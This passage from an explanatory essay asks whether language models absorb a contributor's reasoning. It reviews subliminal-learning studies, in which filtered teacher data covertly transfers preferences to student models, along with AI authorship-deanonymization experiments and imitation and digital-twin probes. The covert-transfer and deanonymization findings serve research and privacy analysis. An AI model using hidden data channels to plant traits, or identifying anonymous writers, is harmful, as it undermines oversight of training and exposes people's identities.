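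Later experiments overturned both restrictions. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) produced the effect in a small model with full fine-tuning and a non-adaptive optimizer. In *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026) found that Nief and colleagues had used one learning rate, or step size, for every rank. When Feng's team tuned the rate separately for each rank, the peak in the middle disappeared and the smallest add-ons transferred the preference most strongly. With 25,800 number lists, a student with the smallest add-on named the cat as its favourite animal 87% of the time, compared with 3% for a fully fine-tuned student. With 500,000 lists, full fine-tuning also transferred the preference strongly.

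Subliminal learning is therefore not just an artifact of LoRA, though LoRA makes it much easier to produce. The steering-vector account, without its claim about optimizers, is still a plausible partial explanation. The same data can leave a strong trait under one training recipe and almost none under another, so showing that a developer used a contributor's work does not establish how much that work changed the model.

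Nief and colleagues also found that the result can depend on the prompt. They fine-tuned a student model on numbers generated by a teacher model with a preference for wolves, using an opening instruction that called the student ChatGPT. The student named a wolf in 97.9% of its answers with the same instruction, 13.0% with no instruction, and 0.9% with an instruction that called it Qwen. A tester who tried only one of the last two conditions could have concluded that nothing had transferred.

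### Why a human contributor is different

These experiments mostly use a teacher and a student that started as the same model. Tang and colleagues tested how much this matters by comparing students with control students that had learned from a teacher without the preference. When teacher and student were the same model from the Pythia family, 97% of students gave the target animal a higher probability than any control did. Among those students, the median gain was 35.3 percentage points. When the two models had different starting weights and had seen their pretraining data in different orders, only 19% of students beat every control, and their median gain was 0.8 points. The effect can occur without a shared base model, but it is usually much weaker.

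The steering-vector account suggests why. A push towards cats changes which numbers a model chooses in ways that depend on its particular weights, and a copy with the same weights can learn the push from those numbers. A person has no such weights, so even if Brandt's sympathy for tenants affected the numbers he picked, we have no reason to expect the same connection inside a language model. Subliminal learning therefore does not show that a model could infer his views on eviction from his shopping lists.

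Preferences can pass more readily between different models when the teacher writes ordinary prose. Feng and colleagues describe experiments in which a teacher with a preference, such as favouring the United Kingdom, answered everyday questions. Filters removed every answer that seemed to reveal the preference, but other models trained on the remaining answers still acquired it. Later investigations traced this to subtle cues in the meaning of the answers, and human readers could often identify these cues. A person's writing can contain such cues too, so they are a more plausible way for a contributor to influence a model than hidden patterns in numbers.

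Training on human-written text can also give a model a preference that the writers never had. Feng and colleagues trained student models on pairs of answers from existing collections, including the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange. They chose the pairs for which telling a model to love owls most increased its preference for one answer over the other. Student models trained on these pairs began to bring up owls. The preference came from how the pairs were selected, not from the people who wrote the answers.

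Brandt's influence might still spread through subliminal learning if a developer fine-tuned a model on his rulings, had it write training data on other subjects, and used that data to fine-tune another copy of the same base model. *Beyond Owls* (2026) shows that a learned skill can transfer this way. A student model got better at counting letters after training on unrelated text from a teacher model that had been trained on that task. Similarly, the second model might give more weight to hardship even though its own training data contained nothing by Brandt and nothing about tenancy.

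Any such inheritance would probably be imprecise. Zhao and Zhong (2026), in *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning*, instructed teachers to prefer particular colours, animals or cities, then measured how each student's probabilities changed for 30 possible answers. In 75.3% of cases, some other answer gained more than the teacher's favourite. A teacher told to prefer emerald, for instance, could push its student more towards green than towards emerald. A model at the end of Brandt's chain might likewise become generally lenient without learning his way of weighing a case.

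### How much of a person's work is needed?

Researchers have studied this question most directly in image models. In *How Many Van Goghs Does It Take to Van Gogh?*, Verma, Rassin and colleagues (2024) looked for an imitation threshold, the smallest number of training images from which a model can recognizably reproduce a person's face or an artist's style. They compared different people and styles within existing models. The ideal experiment would train many models, each with a different number of images of the same person, but they estimated that this would cost about $10 million for someone with 100,000 images.

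They assembled four sets of 400 names: celebrities, politicians, and artists in classical and modern styles. For each name, they searched the training captions and used image-recognition software to estimate how many of the matching images showed that person or style. They then had versions of Stable Diffusion, an open image generator, produce 1,000 pictures per name and scored their similarity to the training images. They sorted the names by number of training images and used a statistical method to find the point where the scores jumped.

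| Set of names | Threshold in images, Stable Diffusion 1.1 and 1.5 | Threshold in images, Stable Diffusion 2.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Classical art styles | 112 | 185 |
| Modern art styles | 198 | 241 |
| Politicians | 234 | 369 |
| Celebrities | 364 | 527 |

People broadly agreed with the thresholds. Fifteen participants rated generated pictures of 40 celebrities, and their judgements of which celebrities the model could imitate matched the threshold 82.5% of the time. One art expert's judgements of 20 art styles matched it 95% of the time.

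However, the figures describe groups and do not guarantee anything for an individual. The method assumes that people in a set differ only in how many images of them the training data contains, and that every image affects the model equally. Politicians probably have a lower threshold than celebrities because more of their pictures show them alone. The actor Thandiwe Newton appeared to be an exception, with a high imitation score from only 172 images, until the researchers found another 12,177 under the spelling "Thandie". The thresholds apply only to pretraining, and a developer who fine-tunes a model on one artist may need far fewer images.

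The closest equivalent for text is *Panza* (2024), which describes models fine-tuned on individual people's emails. On MAUVE, a measure of how closely generated text resembles human text, each model scored between 0.6 and 1.0 against its own user's emails and close to zero against anyone else's. All the models conveyed the requested content about equally well, so the difference was in prose style. The study also tested different numbers of training emails and includes a warning that an impostor would need only a small number to imitate someone. Stropkay and colleagues, by contrast, gave every model the same amount of text, so their 643,041 tokens were enough but may be far more than necessary.

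Learning how someone makes decisions may take much more data. McIlroy-Young and colleagues found that 1,000 games, or tens of thousands of moves, were too few for a personal chess model to predict a player's moves better than a general one. The amount needed also depends on what the model can already do. Liu and colleagues note that one of the distilled models they studied had learned from only about 800 examples, chosen mainly to bring out reasoning it already had. A few hundred rulings might be enough to make a model appeal to hardship more often, but not to teach it when Brandt would set hardship aside.

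A text version of the image study would need an open pretraining collection and several hundred contributors with different amounts of writing in it. The researchers would have to count writing under pen names and long quotations in other people's work to avoid repeating the Newton mistake. To measure reasoning style, they would also need each contributor's decisions on new cases, because no existing software can score the similarity of two arguments the way face recognition scores the similarity of two portraits.

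## Does naming an author from unseen text show absorption?

In April 2026 the journalist Kelsey Piper gave Claude Opus 4.7, a model from Anthropic, 125 words from an unpublished column and asked who had written them. It named Piper as the most likely author. Piper writes in *I can never talk to an AI anonymously again* (2026) that, to rule out that the model had found her name in her account, she used a private chat with memory off, asked a friend to repeat the test on his computer, and ran it again through the API, the interface that programmers use. The model gave the same answer each time.

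The column was about political television, which is close to Piper's usual subjects, so she also tried less typical writing. Opus 4.7 named her from a school progress report, a film review, a college application essay she had written 15 years earlier, and about 500 words of a fantasy novel. It failed on passages by friends who had published little under their own names, but several of its wrong guesses were mutual friends. Piper thinks people pick up writing habits from their subculture. If she is right, a model can recognise a person's circle without knowing anything about that person.

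Other writers soon repeated the test. Marginal Revolution's *Will AI end anonymity?* (2026) quotes the columnist Megan McArdle, whom Opus 4.7 identified from 1,441 words of an unpublished romance novel, 1,132 words of a science-fiction novel and 124 words of a eulogy. Hanania, in *Can AI Replace Me Already?*, reports the same result with about 500 words on the *Iliad*, a subject he had never published on. Semafor's *AI tools are making online anonymity increasingly difficult* (2026) describes another success, but the passage came from a book published in 2019, so the model may have memorized it. These are a few trials, all by well-known writers, and writers whom the model fails to name have less reason to publish the result.

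Results are more mixed when the test is repeated. In *A case study on truesight capabilities of Claude Opus 4.7*, Olli Järviniemi gave the model two short chat messages about its ability to pick him out from a list of Finns. In 30 attempts, it named him 12 times and Kaj Sotala, another Finnish writer on the same forum, 17 times. If Sotala had run the test on a similar message of his own, he might have concluded that the model recognised his writing, even though it also attributed Järviniemi's messages to him.

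### A test on 18,677 texts

Desai and colleagues ran a much larger version of this test. Each prompt contained one text and asked the model to name the author, or give the username if the text was a Reddit comment, even if it was unsure. The model had to list its observations with quotations from the text, weigh them and state its confidence. It had no web access, list of candidates or writing samples for comparison. The researchers used APIs because, in an early run, Anthropic's coding tool Claude Code had quoted the account holder's email address while attributing a text that person had written.

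The test is informative about training because the model gets no outside help. *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (2026) describes a method that gives models web search and a pool of candidates, so a correct match may depend on pages the model found during the test. *Author Representation Strategies for Zero-Shot Authorship Attribution* (2026) reports that open models were ineffective when given only the authors' names, but did better with writing samples or descriptions of each author's style. Those samples and descriptions supply knowledge that is missing from the models' weights.

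To rule out verbatim memorization, Desai and colleagues used private texts and recent texts. The private texts were peer reviews whose authorship had never been public. Most came from the 2020 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), where one of the researchers had been a program chair. The recent texts appeared online after Claude Opus 5.5 was released on 22 September 2026. The researchers removed names and bylines but left in citations, including self-citations.

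| Type of text | Number | Claude Fable 5.2 named the author | Claude Opus 5.5 named the author |
|---|---|---|---|
| ICML 2020 reviews (private) | 15,136 | 55% | 49% |
| Other private reviews | 398 | 56% | 41% |
| Public journal reviews | 1,559 | 21% | 15% |
| Research papers on language processing | 120 | 46% | 35% |
| Stories and novel excerpts | 206 | 32% | 20% |
| Reddit comments of 200 words or more | 1,258 | 31% | 17% |

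For papers, naming any co-author counted as correct. The result for public reviews is low partly because about half of them were AI-written, according to the detector Pangram. Without those, Fable 5.2 named 39% of the reviewers.

The ICML result is the strongest. *What the End of Anonymous Writing Means for Academia* (Weinberg, 2026) quotes an earlier summary of the study that gave 56% for private reviews, but that figure apparently referred to the smaller private set, which came from only six people. The ICML reviews came from 3,342. They also avoid a small doubt about the recent texts, which is that Fable 5.2's training could have included them. The model came out about ten days after the researchers finished collecting those texts, and its stated training cutoff of June 2026 may not rule this out, because such dates generally cover only pretraining. When the researchers gave Fable 5.2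 the conference's public list of 3,672 reviewers, its accuracy on a sample of 2,000 reviews rose from 55% to 76%. Many of its wrong answers therefore came from failing to find the right name rather than from having no information about the reviewer.

Fable 5.2 was also more often right when its stated confidence was higher. On the public texts it was right 27% of the time overall. A quarter of its answers had a stated confidence of 25% or more, and 87% of those were right. It named the wrong person with a confidence of 80% or more in only 0.3% of all answers. Not every model's confidence is this reliable. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash had an average confidence of 43% but was right about 5% of the time. A tester should check a model's confidence on texts whose authors are known before relying on it.

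A contributor who runs the test once may also get an unrepresentative answer. In five runs on the Reddit comments, Fable 5.2's overall accuracy stayed between 29.9% and 31.1%, but for 12% of comments it named the right user in some runs and not in others. The model was right every time for 25% of comments and never for 63%.

### Which authors can a model name?

The people models can name tend to have a large public presence. On Reddit, Desai and colleagues counted each user's posts and comments in the same community over a year. Fable 5.2 named the author of 2% of comments by users with none, 13% for users with up to 50, and 69% for users with more than 500. It named the writer of 4% of stories when the writer had no profile on the book-review site Goodreads, and of every story when the writer had more than 10,000 ratings there. It also did better with longer texts, naming the writer of 14%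 of stories under 500 words and 43% of those over 4,000, so Piper's 125 words are probably a poor guide to how much text a model would need to identify an average writer.

Nobody outside the companies that train these models can count how often a person appears in the training data. Desai and colleagues therefore gave each model only a name or username and asked it to rate its familiarity with that person from 0 to 3. The ratings were good predictors of whether a model could identify a text's author. Opus 5.5 named the writer of 92% of stories by authors it rated as very familiar, but of under 2% of texts by people it rated as completely unfamiliar. On Reddit, the rating separated accounts the model could identify from those it could not with an AUROC of 89%, compared with 78% for posting activity.

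The rating gives a contributor a quick first check, but it may reflect fame more than anything absorbed from the author's writing. Ratings from Gemini 4 Argon, a Google model, were about as good as Opus 5.5's own ratings at predicting which stories Opus 5.5 could attribute. For the ICML reviewers, the best measure of exposure that did not involve asking the model was how often a reviewer's name appeared near the name of a machine-learning conference in an open collection of training text. Its correlation with Fable 5.2's accuracy was only 0.31, compared with 0.13 for the number of papers the reviewer had written and 0.11 for their citations. The name count includes pages that other people wrote, so it measures exposure to the person as well as to their work.

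The rating can also miss people the model can identify. In *Claude knows who you are*, Stevens (2026) reports that Opus 4.7 denied knowing him by name but identified him from two new paragraphs about jiu-jitsu, a subject he had hardly written about. His prompt told the model that other copies had already identified him, which may have encouraged it to guess, but he could not get it to produce his name from that introduction without the paragraphs.

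Reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much a model reasons before it answers, matters most for people who are slightly familiar to the model. When Desai and colleagues raised it from the lowest setting to the highest, accuracy rose from 8% to 38% for Reddit accounts that Fable 5.2 rated a little familiar, although there were only 19 such accounts. For very familiar accounts, accuracy stayed near 90%. A test at low effort could therefore miss a contributor whom the same model would name at a higher setting.

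A model may also decline to name someone it can recognise. *Claude doesn't know who you are*, a follow-up to Stevens's post, reports that the next version, Opus 4.8, refused much more often and never identified the follow-up's author when it did guess. Some readers suspected Anthropic had trained the model to avoid the task, while others thought its abilities had declined more generally. Desai and colleagues found that Fable 5.2 gave no answer for 323 of the 1,258 Reddit comments through Claude Code, but for only 14 through the API. The weights were presumably the same in both cases, so a refusal or a wrong guess cannot show that a model holds no information about a contributor, even if the developer claims to have removed it.

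### Wording or content?

A model can use any clue in a text to name its author, so a correct answer does not show whether the model relied on prose style, reasoning style or something else, such as the subject.

To test how often a model could name an author from the subject alone, Desai and colleagues took 34 recent papers that Pangram had labelled human-written. They gave Opus 5.5 part of each paper and asked it to name one junior and one senior researcher who worked on the problem. At least one of the two names was a co-author for 12% of papers when the model saw five keywords, and for 53% when it saw the title and abstract. When they gave it the full text and asked who had written it, the figure was 76%.

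Desai and colleagues conclude that topic alone is not enough to name a paper's authors, but the title and abstract accounted for most of the successes, and the full text added only about eight papers. Those additional successes may come from citations rather than prose, since Fable 5.2 named a co-author for 72% of papers that cited their authors' own work but for 42% of those that did not. An abstract also contains some of the authors' prose, so the 53% does not measure topic alone.

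Topic helps much less in identifying peer reviewers, because many people could review the same paper. Opus 5.5 named the reviewer for 2% of 789 public reviews when it saw only the reviewed paper's title and abstract, and for 28% when it saw the full review. The difference must come from the review itself, but a review reflects its author's opinions, expertise and favourite references as well as their wording. Fable 5.2 named 80% of public reviewers who cited their own work and 17% of those who did not. Only 106 of the 1,559 reviews included such a citation, so these citations explain only part of the overall result.

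Rewriting a text tests more directly whether identifying its author depends on the wording. Desai and colleagues had Gemini 4 Argon rewrite each text twice, with instructions to hide the author's style but keep the content and meaning. Opus 5.5 then tried to name the authors again.

| Type of text | Original | Rewritten (average of two versions) | Share of accuracy that remained |
|---|---|---|---|
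| Private reviews | 41.2% | 15.6% | 38% |
| Reddit comments | 16.8% | 10.4% | 62% |
| Public reviews (subset) | 20.8% | 14.8% | 71% |
| Stories | 20.1% | 16.4% | 81% |
| Papers | 34.7% | 31.4% | 90% |

The models kept almost all of their accuracy on papers after the wording was changed, which fits the result for titles and abstracts. They lost most of it on private reviews, so wording probably mattered much more there. But the table may overstate the role of prose, because rewriting can remove small details of content and the models rarely name an author when a text looks AI-written. Rewriting can also leave some of the author's phrasing in place, which would make prose seem less important than it is.

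Järviniemi's experiments also give mixed evidence. Opus 4.7 recognised his proof of the Pythagorean theorem in Finnish and in an English translation, which suggests that it relied on the content. In another test, he shortened an essay from the end until the model stopped naming him. Removing one sentence reduced its successes from six in 12 attempts to none, and he took this as evidence that the model used his style. The sentence has an unusual construction, but in it he also distinguishes two possible motives for his own attitude and decides between them, which could be a habit of reasoning. Deleting the sentence removes both the wording and the reasoning, so the test doesn't show which one the model used.

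The models' explanations combine several kinds of clue. When Fable 5.2 identified one reviewer, it cited a self-description as a wellbeing researcher, a specialist's view of the link between economic growth and happiness, and British spelling with slightly non-native syntax. On the ICML reviews, its correct answers were more likely than its wrong ones to mention technical reasoning or earlier research. This is the study's closest evidence about reasoning style, but it relies on the model's explanations, and Piper found such explanations unreliable. Claude justified one correct guess by telling her that effective altruists famously love the film she had reviewed, which she doubts. When Desai and colleagues checked factual claims in other models' explanations of the ICML reviews, outside sources supported 96% of those that could be assessed, but the true facts a model cites may not be the reason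 for its answer.

### What a correct name shows

If a model can identify who wrote private or newly written texts far more often than chance, its weights must connect people's names with features that recur in their writing, because it can't be relying only on recall of those texts. A search for copied passages would miss this connection.

A model can link a text to its author using information from outside that person's own work, just as it might recognise Adler from other lawyers' complaints. It may name Brandt because it has learned which tribunal handles disputes in that town, or that he opposes evictions in winter, or because the ruling mentions his earlier career as a nurse. If a law blogger complains that he always begins with the children in the home, the model can even learn something true about his reasoning style without training on any of his rulings.

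Knowing about a habit is also different from adopting it. A lawyer who often appears before Brandt knows that Brandt starts with hardship, but may still start with the lease when advising a client. A model could likewise use what it knows about Brandt to answer "who wrote this?" but not use it when a tenant asks for advice. Desai and colleagues found that models can sometimes imitate the users they recognise, but there too the models were responding to a request about a particular person.

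A recognition test measures only the model trained with the contributor's data, while the counterfactual definition compares that model with one trained without it. Suppose, using invented figures, that the first model names Brandt as the author of 60% of his new rulings, and that a model trained without his rulings, but with everything others wrote about him, names him for 45%. His own text then adds 15 percentage points to recognition. That difference shows influence only on how the model names authors, and its decisions about tenants might be the same with or without his rulings.

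### Controls that would separate the explanations

The easiest control is to test rulings by Brandt's colleagues as well as his own. If the model names Brandt for half of his rulings and for a third of theirs, much of its apparent success comes from guessing his name often, regardless of who wrote the ruling. The colleagues should be about as well known as Brandt, since a model may default to the most famous member of a group. Järviniemi's result with Sotala shows why this matters even when the model names the right person.

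To separate reasoning from other clues, a tester could start with the design suggested earlier for human judges. The judges all decide the same disputes, and someone else rewrites their reasons in neutral prose. An editor would also remove biographical details and favourite citations. The tester would then prepare a second version of each of Brandt's rulings, with the same facts and outcome but with the considerations ordered and emphasised as Adler would. If the model named Brandt from the neutral version but not from the rearranged one, it would be relying on how he orders and weighs considerations. None of these studies ran such a test. Desai and colleagues rewrote the wording in their experiments but did not separate reasoning from opinions and expertise.

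This would still not show where the model had learned Brandt's habits. To find that out, the developer would have to compare models trained with and without his rulings, while keeping other people's writing about him in both. Using a model from before he began publishing as the comparison would be easier but weaker evidence, because newer models are generally better at naming authors. Fable 5.2 named almost twice as many Reddit users as Opus 5.5, which had come out less than two months earlier.

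To find out whether Brandt's rulings had changed how the model ordinarily reasons, the tester would have to give both models new tenancy disputes, without asking about authors or mentioning Brandt, and compare how often each one raises hardship before the lease.

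## Can imitation probes show that a model reasons like a given person?

In an imitation probe, a tester gives a model new questions, asks it to answer as a particular person would, and scores its answers against the person's own. The result depends heavily on the scoring method. Most published tests measure whether the prose sounds like the person, fewer measure whether the model gives the same answers, and very few examine the reasons behind the answers.

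### Measuring similarity in prose

The classic measure is Burrows's Delta, which the literary scholar John Burrows introduced in 2002. It uses the commonest words in a collection of texts, such as "the", "but" and "if", because writers use these at fairly steady rates without thinking about it. For each word, the tester takes its rate in one text, subtracts the average rate across the collection, and divides by the standard deviation, which measures how much the rate usually varies between texts. This gives a z-score, z, which puts frequent and less frequent words on the same scale. Delta is the average gap between the z-scores of two texts, A and B, over n words:

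Δ(A, B) = (1/n) × Σ |zᵢ(A) − zᵢ(B)|

Suppose a model writes a ruling in Brandt's manner and uses "but" 6.5 times per 1,000 words. If tribunal rulings average 5 with a standard deviation of 1, the z-score is 1.5. Here are invented z-scores for three words:

| Word | Model's ruling | Brandt's rulings | Adler's rulings |
|---|---|---|---|
| the | −1.0 | −0.4 | 0.8 |
| but | 1.5 | 1.2 | −0.5 |
| if | 0.0 | 0.4 | 1.4 |

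The gaps between the model's ruling and Brandt's are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.4, so Delta is 0.43. For Adler the gaps are 1.8, 2.0 and 1.4, so Delta is 1.73. The model's ruling is much closer to Brandt's prose, but the table contains no information about how either judge weighs a lease against a cold flat. A real test would compare the frequencies of a hundred words or more.

Authorship embeddings replace the word list with a neural network, which learns to turn texts into vectors much as the chess network did with games. Testers usually compare two vectors by cosine similarity, which is 1 when they point in the same direction. Authorship verification uses a measure of this kind to decide whether two texts have the same author, while authorship attribution picks the most likely author from a list. Miralles-González, Huertas-Tato and colleagues (2025) describe a newer approach in *One-Shot Style Transfer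 LLM Log-Probabilities for Authorship Attribution and Verification*. A language model rewrites a text in neutral prose, and the tester measures how easily a model can predict the original from the neutral version when it is also given a sample by the suspected author. If the sample makes the original much easier to predict, the two probably share a style.

Topic affects all of these measures. A ruling about an assault contains more of "he" and "she" than one about a boundary fence, whoever writes it. Miralles-González and colleagues cite work by Mikros and Argiri, who examined features that should in theory be independent of topic and found that many were not. Embeddings have the same problem, though perhaps less than one would expect. In *Can Authorship Representation Learning Capture Stylistic Features?* (2023), Wang, Aggazzotti and colleagues hid all nouns, main verbs, adjectives and adverbs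 from a network during training, which removed nearly half of the text in some collections. The network became only slightly worse at finding other texts by the same author. They concluded that such embeddings capture mostly style, but doubt that anyone can remove all the content from a text and leave its style intact.

### How well models imitate ordinary writers

*Catch Me If You Can?* tested how well six models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash, could imitate 400 everyday writers. The models were given five samples of a person's writing and a summary of a real text by that person, and had to write the text in the person's style. As a baseline, four of the models wrote from the summary alone. The table gives the results for Gemini 2.0 Flash, which were fairly typical.

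| Type of writing | Verifier accepted it as the person's: with samples | Without samples | Person among the top five candidates: with samples | Without samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| News articles | 97% | 94% | 92% | 88% |
| Emails | 96% | 86% | 60% | 29% |
| Reddit posts | 66% | 53% | 36% | 19% |
| Blogs | 21% | 10% | 44% | 20% |

Topic can badly mislead a tester. For news, the verifier accepted 94% of articles from a model that had never seen a sample of the journalist's writing, probably because each journalist covered particular subjects and the summary revealed the subject. Adding samples raised acceptance by only three or four points. Samples helped more with informal writing, but the verifier still rejected about four blog posts in five. Raising the number of samples from two to ten made little difference. Choosing samples on the same subject as the new text made attribution worse,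 perhaps because a narrow set shows less of a writer's range.

Sawant (2026), in *Theory-Grounded Evaluation Exposes the Authorship Gap in LLM Personalization*, added human baselines. The open model Qwen 3 wrote 1,000 posts in the style of 50 bloggers, using methods that ranged from a bare summary to a set of samples with contrasting posts by other people. Measured with the authorship embedding LUAR, real posts had an average similarity of 0.756 when they were by the same blogger and 0.626 when they were by different bloggers. The model's posts scored between 0.484 and 0.508 against their targets, so they were less similar to the target blogger's writing than different bloggers' posts were, on average, to each other.

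The imitation may still have partly succeeded. Qwen 3's own habits appeared in everything it wrote, which lowers its similarity to any human. Among model-written posts alone, LUAR distinguished those with the same target from those with different targets with an AUROC of 92%, although part of this may be topic, since posts for the same target came from summaries of that person's writing. In the longer *PersonalBench* (Sawant, 2026), the model's posts were slightly more similar to their own targets (0.497) than to the wrong bloggers (0.459). Tests for imitation should therefore consider the difference between the scores for the right and wrong person as well as the raw score.

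Sawant also found two ways a careless probe can produce a false success. When the prompt included the first sentence of the original post, an AI judge accepted half of the model's posts as the blogger's own, even though the model had no other information about the blogger. With a neutral summary instead, it accepted 22%. In another test, an AI judge picked out five traits of each blogger's style and checked posts for them. Posts the model wrote from an AI-written profile of the blogger showed 54% of the traits, while the blogger's real posts showed 43%. The judge was apparently rewarding the model for following the kind of description an AI would write.

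People's judgements can also be unreliable. In *Can You Make It Sound Like You?*, Baumler, Bao and colleagues had 81 people edit AI drafts of personal texts, such as wedding vows, until they sounded right. The participants felt that the edited texts represented them well, but LUAR measured the texts as closer to the model's style than to the participants' unaided writing. If Brandt reads a model's ruling and feels that it sounds like him, that is weak evidence that the model has captured his style or his reasoning.

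Friends and colleagues are stricter judges of an imitation. Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues (2026), in *Who are you?*, built a system that imitates one of the researchers by drawing on ten years of that person's messages. An interrogator who knew the researcher chatted with two anonymous participants and had to decide which was the researcher. Interrogators chose the system over a human friend posing as the researcher in 7 of 10 rounds, and chose the researcher over the system in 13 of 20. With so few rounds, neither result can be distinguished from chance. In earlier games between humans, interrogators had relied on writing style, personality and biographical facts, so even a clear win for the system would not show that it reasons like the researcher. Wellyanto and colleagues also describe a similar test in which fine-tuning on a person's messages better captured everyday chat style, while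 looking up old messages better captured the person's opinions, so a model can apparently improve at one without improving at the other.

Results still conflict on whether imitations can evade authorship verification software. *Authorship Impersonation via LLM Prompting does not Evade Authorship Verification Methods* (2026) found that prompted imitations do not, but some of the attacks mentioned earlier did. Better general reasoning may not improve imitation much. *MIRROR* (2026) found that switching on the step-by-step reasoning mode of Qwen 3 models did not reliably improve personalised writing, and made the smallest model tested slightly worse overall. The models in the two large style benchmarks are well behind the best of late 2026, so their scores don't show what current models can do. Desai and colleagues found that current models can sometimes imitate users they recognise, but nobody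 has yet tested the best of them against human baselines like Sawant's.

### Predicting a person's answers

A model might agree with Brandt even if it writes nothing like him. Eric Schwitzgebel and colleagues partly tested this in *Creating a Large Language Model of a Philosopher* (2023). They fine-tuned GPT-3 on the works of the philosopher Daniel Dennett, then put ten questions to both Dennett and the model. Readers tried to pick out Dennett's answer to each question from a set of five, the other four written by the model. Experts on Dennett's work were right 51% of the time and readers of a philosophy blog 48%, compared with 20% for guessing.

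The fine-tuned GPT-3 produced answers that specialists often took for Dennett's. But they were judging plausibility, and an answer can sound like Dennett while defending a position he rejects. Some may also have picked the right answer from superficial clues. The design also doesn't separate what fine-tuning added from what GPT-3 had already learned about a famous philosopher. Separating them would require asking the original model the same questions.

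Surveys allow a more direct comparison because the model's answer either matches the person's or does not. Park, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, used an AI interviewer to question 1,052 American adults for two hours each. They put each transcript into a model's prompt and asked it to predict the person's answers to the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American attitudes. Participants took the survey again two weeks later because a model is unlikely to predict people's answers more accurately than they repeat them.

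According to the November 2026 version of the study, participants repeated their own answers 79.5% of the time. A model that knew only their demographic details was right 60.4% of the time, and one with both the interview and other survey answers was right 72.8% of the time. Dividing by the participants' own consistency gives 92% for the full simulation, which sounds almost perfect. Stanford HAI, the university's AI institute, used this kind of figure when it reported 85% for an earlier version. But the demographic simulation reaches 76% on the same basis. A fairer summary is the share of the possible improvement that the personal data achieved:

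Share of gap closed = (score − baseline) / (retest − baseline)

Here it is (72.8 − 60.4) / (79.5 − 60.4), or 65%. That is still a substantial gain from personal information. But an open model that Park and colleagues fine-tuned on other participants' data scored 75.2%, so some of the remaining error came from missing information about how people in general answer these questions. The personal data did not improve predictions of choices in economic games with real money at stake, and those choices are arguably closer to decisions like Brandt's than survey answers are.

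Other researchers have built "digital twins", models that predict a person's new answers from a long record of their earlier ones. The best-known collection, Twin-2K-500, covers 2,058 Americans who each answered more than 500 questions. Its twins were right on 71.7% of held-out questions, about 88% of the rate at which participants gave the same answers when asked again. The original study did not compare the twins with a demographic baseline.

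*Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (Peng, Gui and colleagues, 2025) compared digital twins' answers with those of the people they imitate, who were invited to take part in 19 new studies. It scored accuracy by how close the two answers were, so a twin that answers 6 on a seven-point scale when the person answered 5 gets 83%.

| Information about the person | Accuracy | Correlation with people's answers |
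|---|---|---|
| More than 500 answers | 74.8% | 0.20 |
| Demographic details only | 74.6% | 0.15 |
| None | 73.4% | 0.08 |
| None (random answers, no model) | 62.9% | 0.00 |

Using hundreds of answers about a person instead of 14 demographic facts improved accuracy by 0.2 points, which was not statistically significant. The full record did improve the correlation, which measures whether people who gave higher answers to a question also had twins who gave higher answers, but at 0.20 it was still weak. Such differences are hard to see in accuracy scores because most people answer close to the average.

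Scores also depend on the kind of correlation used. Peng and colleagues point out that the first version of Park and colleagues' study reported much higher figures because it correlated answers across questions for each participant. A twin that reproduced only shared judgments, such as rating murder as worse than littering, would score well on that measure for everybody. *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins* (2026) therefore reports accuracy, correlation across people and correlation within one person's profile separately. Peng and colleagues also object that outsiders cannot check how far the interviews had already covered the survey topics.

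*When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* (Wang, Hunt and colleagues, 2026) makes the same point with a thought experiment. Randomly reassigning the twins' answers among the participants would leave every average the same, but the answers would contain no information about any individual. In the paper's reconstructions of 12 behavioural studies with Twin-2K-500, the twins often reproduced the average effects but gave little information about who differed from the average. Newer models improved some results, but not reliably. The shuffle is also a useful check for any imitation probe, because a model that matches Brandt no better than it matches a randomly chosen judge has not imitated Brandt.

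### From answers to reasons

Two people can give the same survey answer for different reasons, as Adler and Brandt did in the heating case. Gu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Can Large Language Models Simulate Human Cognition Beyond Behavioral Imitation?*, tried to test reasons directly. They collected papers by 217 AI researchers and divided each introduction into background, motivation, approach and solution, as a record of how the researcher had tackled the problem. Models had to use material from a researcher's earlier topics to reason through a problem from that researcher's most recent topic. The change of topic was meant to stop models from succeeding by reusing familiar methods and vocabulary.

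Another model, GPT-5-nano, scored the results from 1 to 5 on several dimensions. One was whether the reasoning followed the researcher's usual logical patterns, such as turning a messy problem into symbols.

| Material in the prompt | Llama 3.1 | Qwen 3 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.00 | 3.44 |
| Another researcher's earlier work | 2.73 | 3.26 |
| The researcher's own earlier work | 2.98 | 3.45 |
| The researcher's own work on the test topic | 3.41 | 3.96 |

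A researcher's own work seems to help both models when compared with another researcher's work, but the models do equally well with no material at all. The apparent benefit arises because the wrong person's work made the models perform worse. A probe with only a wrong-person control would have appeared to succeed. The clear gains came from work on the same topic, which Gu and colleagues included to measure leakage.

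Other dimensions show slightly more transfer. With the researcher's own earlier work, the score for avoiding approaches the researcher had criticised rose from 3.20 to 3.32 for Llama and from 3.62 to 3.83 for Qwen. These changes are small, and the scores depend on one AI judge. Gu and colleagues also acknowledge that introductions are polished after the fact and follow the conventions of the field. Still, the pattern fits the finding in *Individualized Cognitive Simulation in Large Language Models* (2025) that models copied novelists' language better than their narrative structure.

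Law offers cleaner material, because judges on the same case often disagree. *How Do LLMs Understand Legal Philosophy?* (2026) tests whether a model can predict a judge's answer to a yes-or-no question from the facts of the case and a profile of the judge's legal philosophy, drawn from past opinions. The researchers withhold the judge's name so the model cannot use what it already knows about that judge. Each case contributes one judge from the majority and one dissenter. Without a profile, the model predicts the same answer for both and is right about exactly one, so its accuracy is always 50% and any improvement must come from the profile. *The Judge Variable* (2025) compares models trained on a single judge's rulings with one trained on many judges' rulings, and tests the models on one another's cases. This is close to the comparison between personal and general chess models.

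### Designing a probe for one contributor

These studies suggest how to test whether a model can reason like Brandt. Adler can serve as the matched control if she has published about as many rulings as he has, on the same kinds of case.

1. The tester writes several hundred new tenancy disputes in neutral prose, without borrowing phrases from either judge, and chooses cases that competent judges could decide either way.
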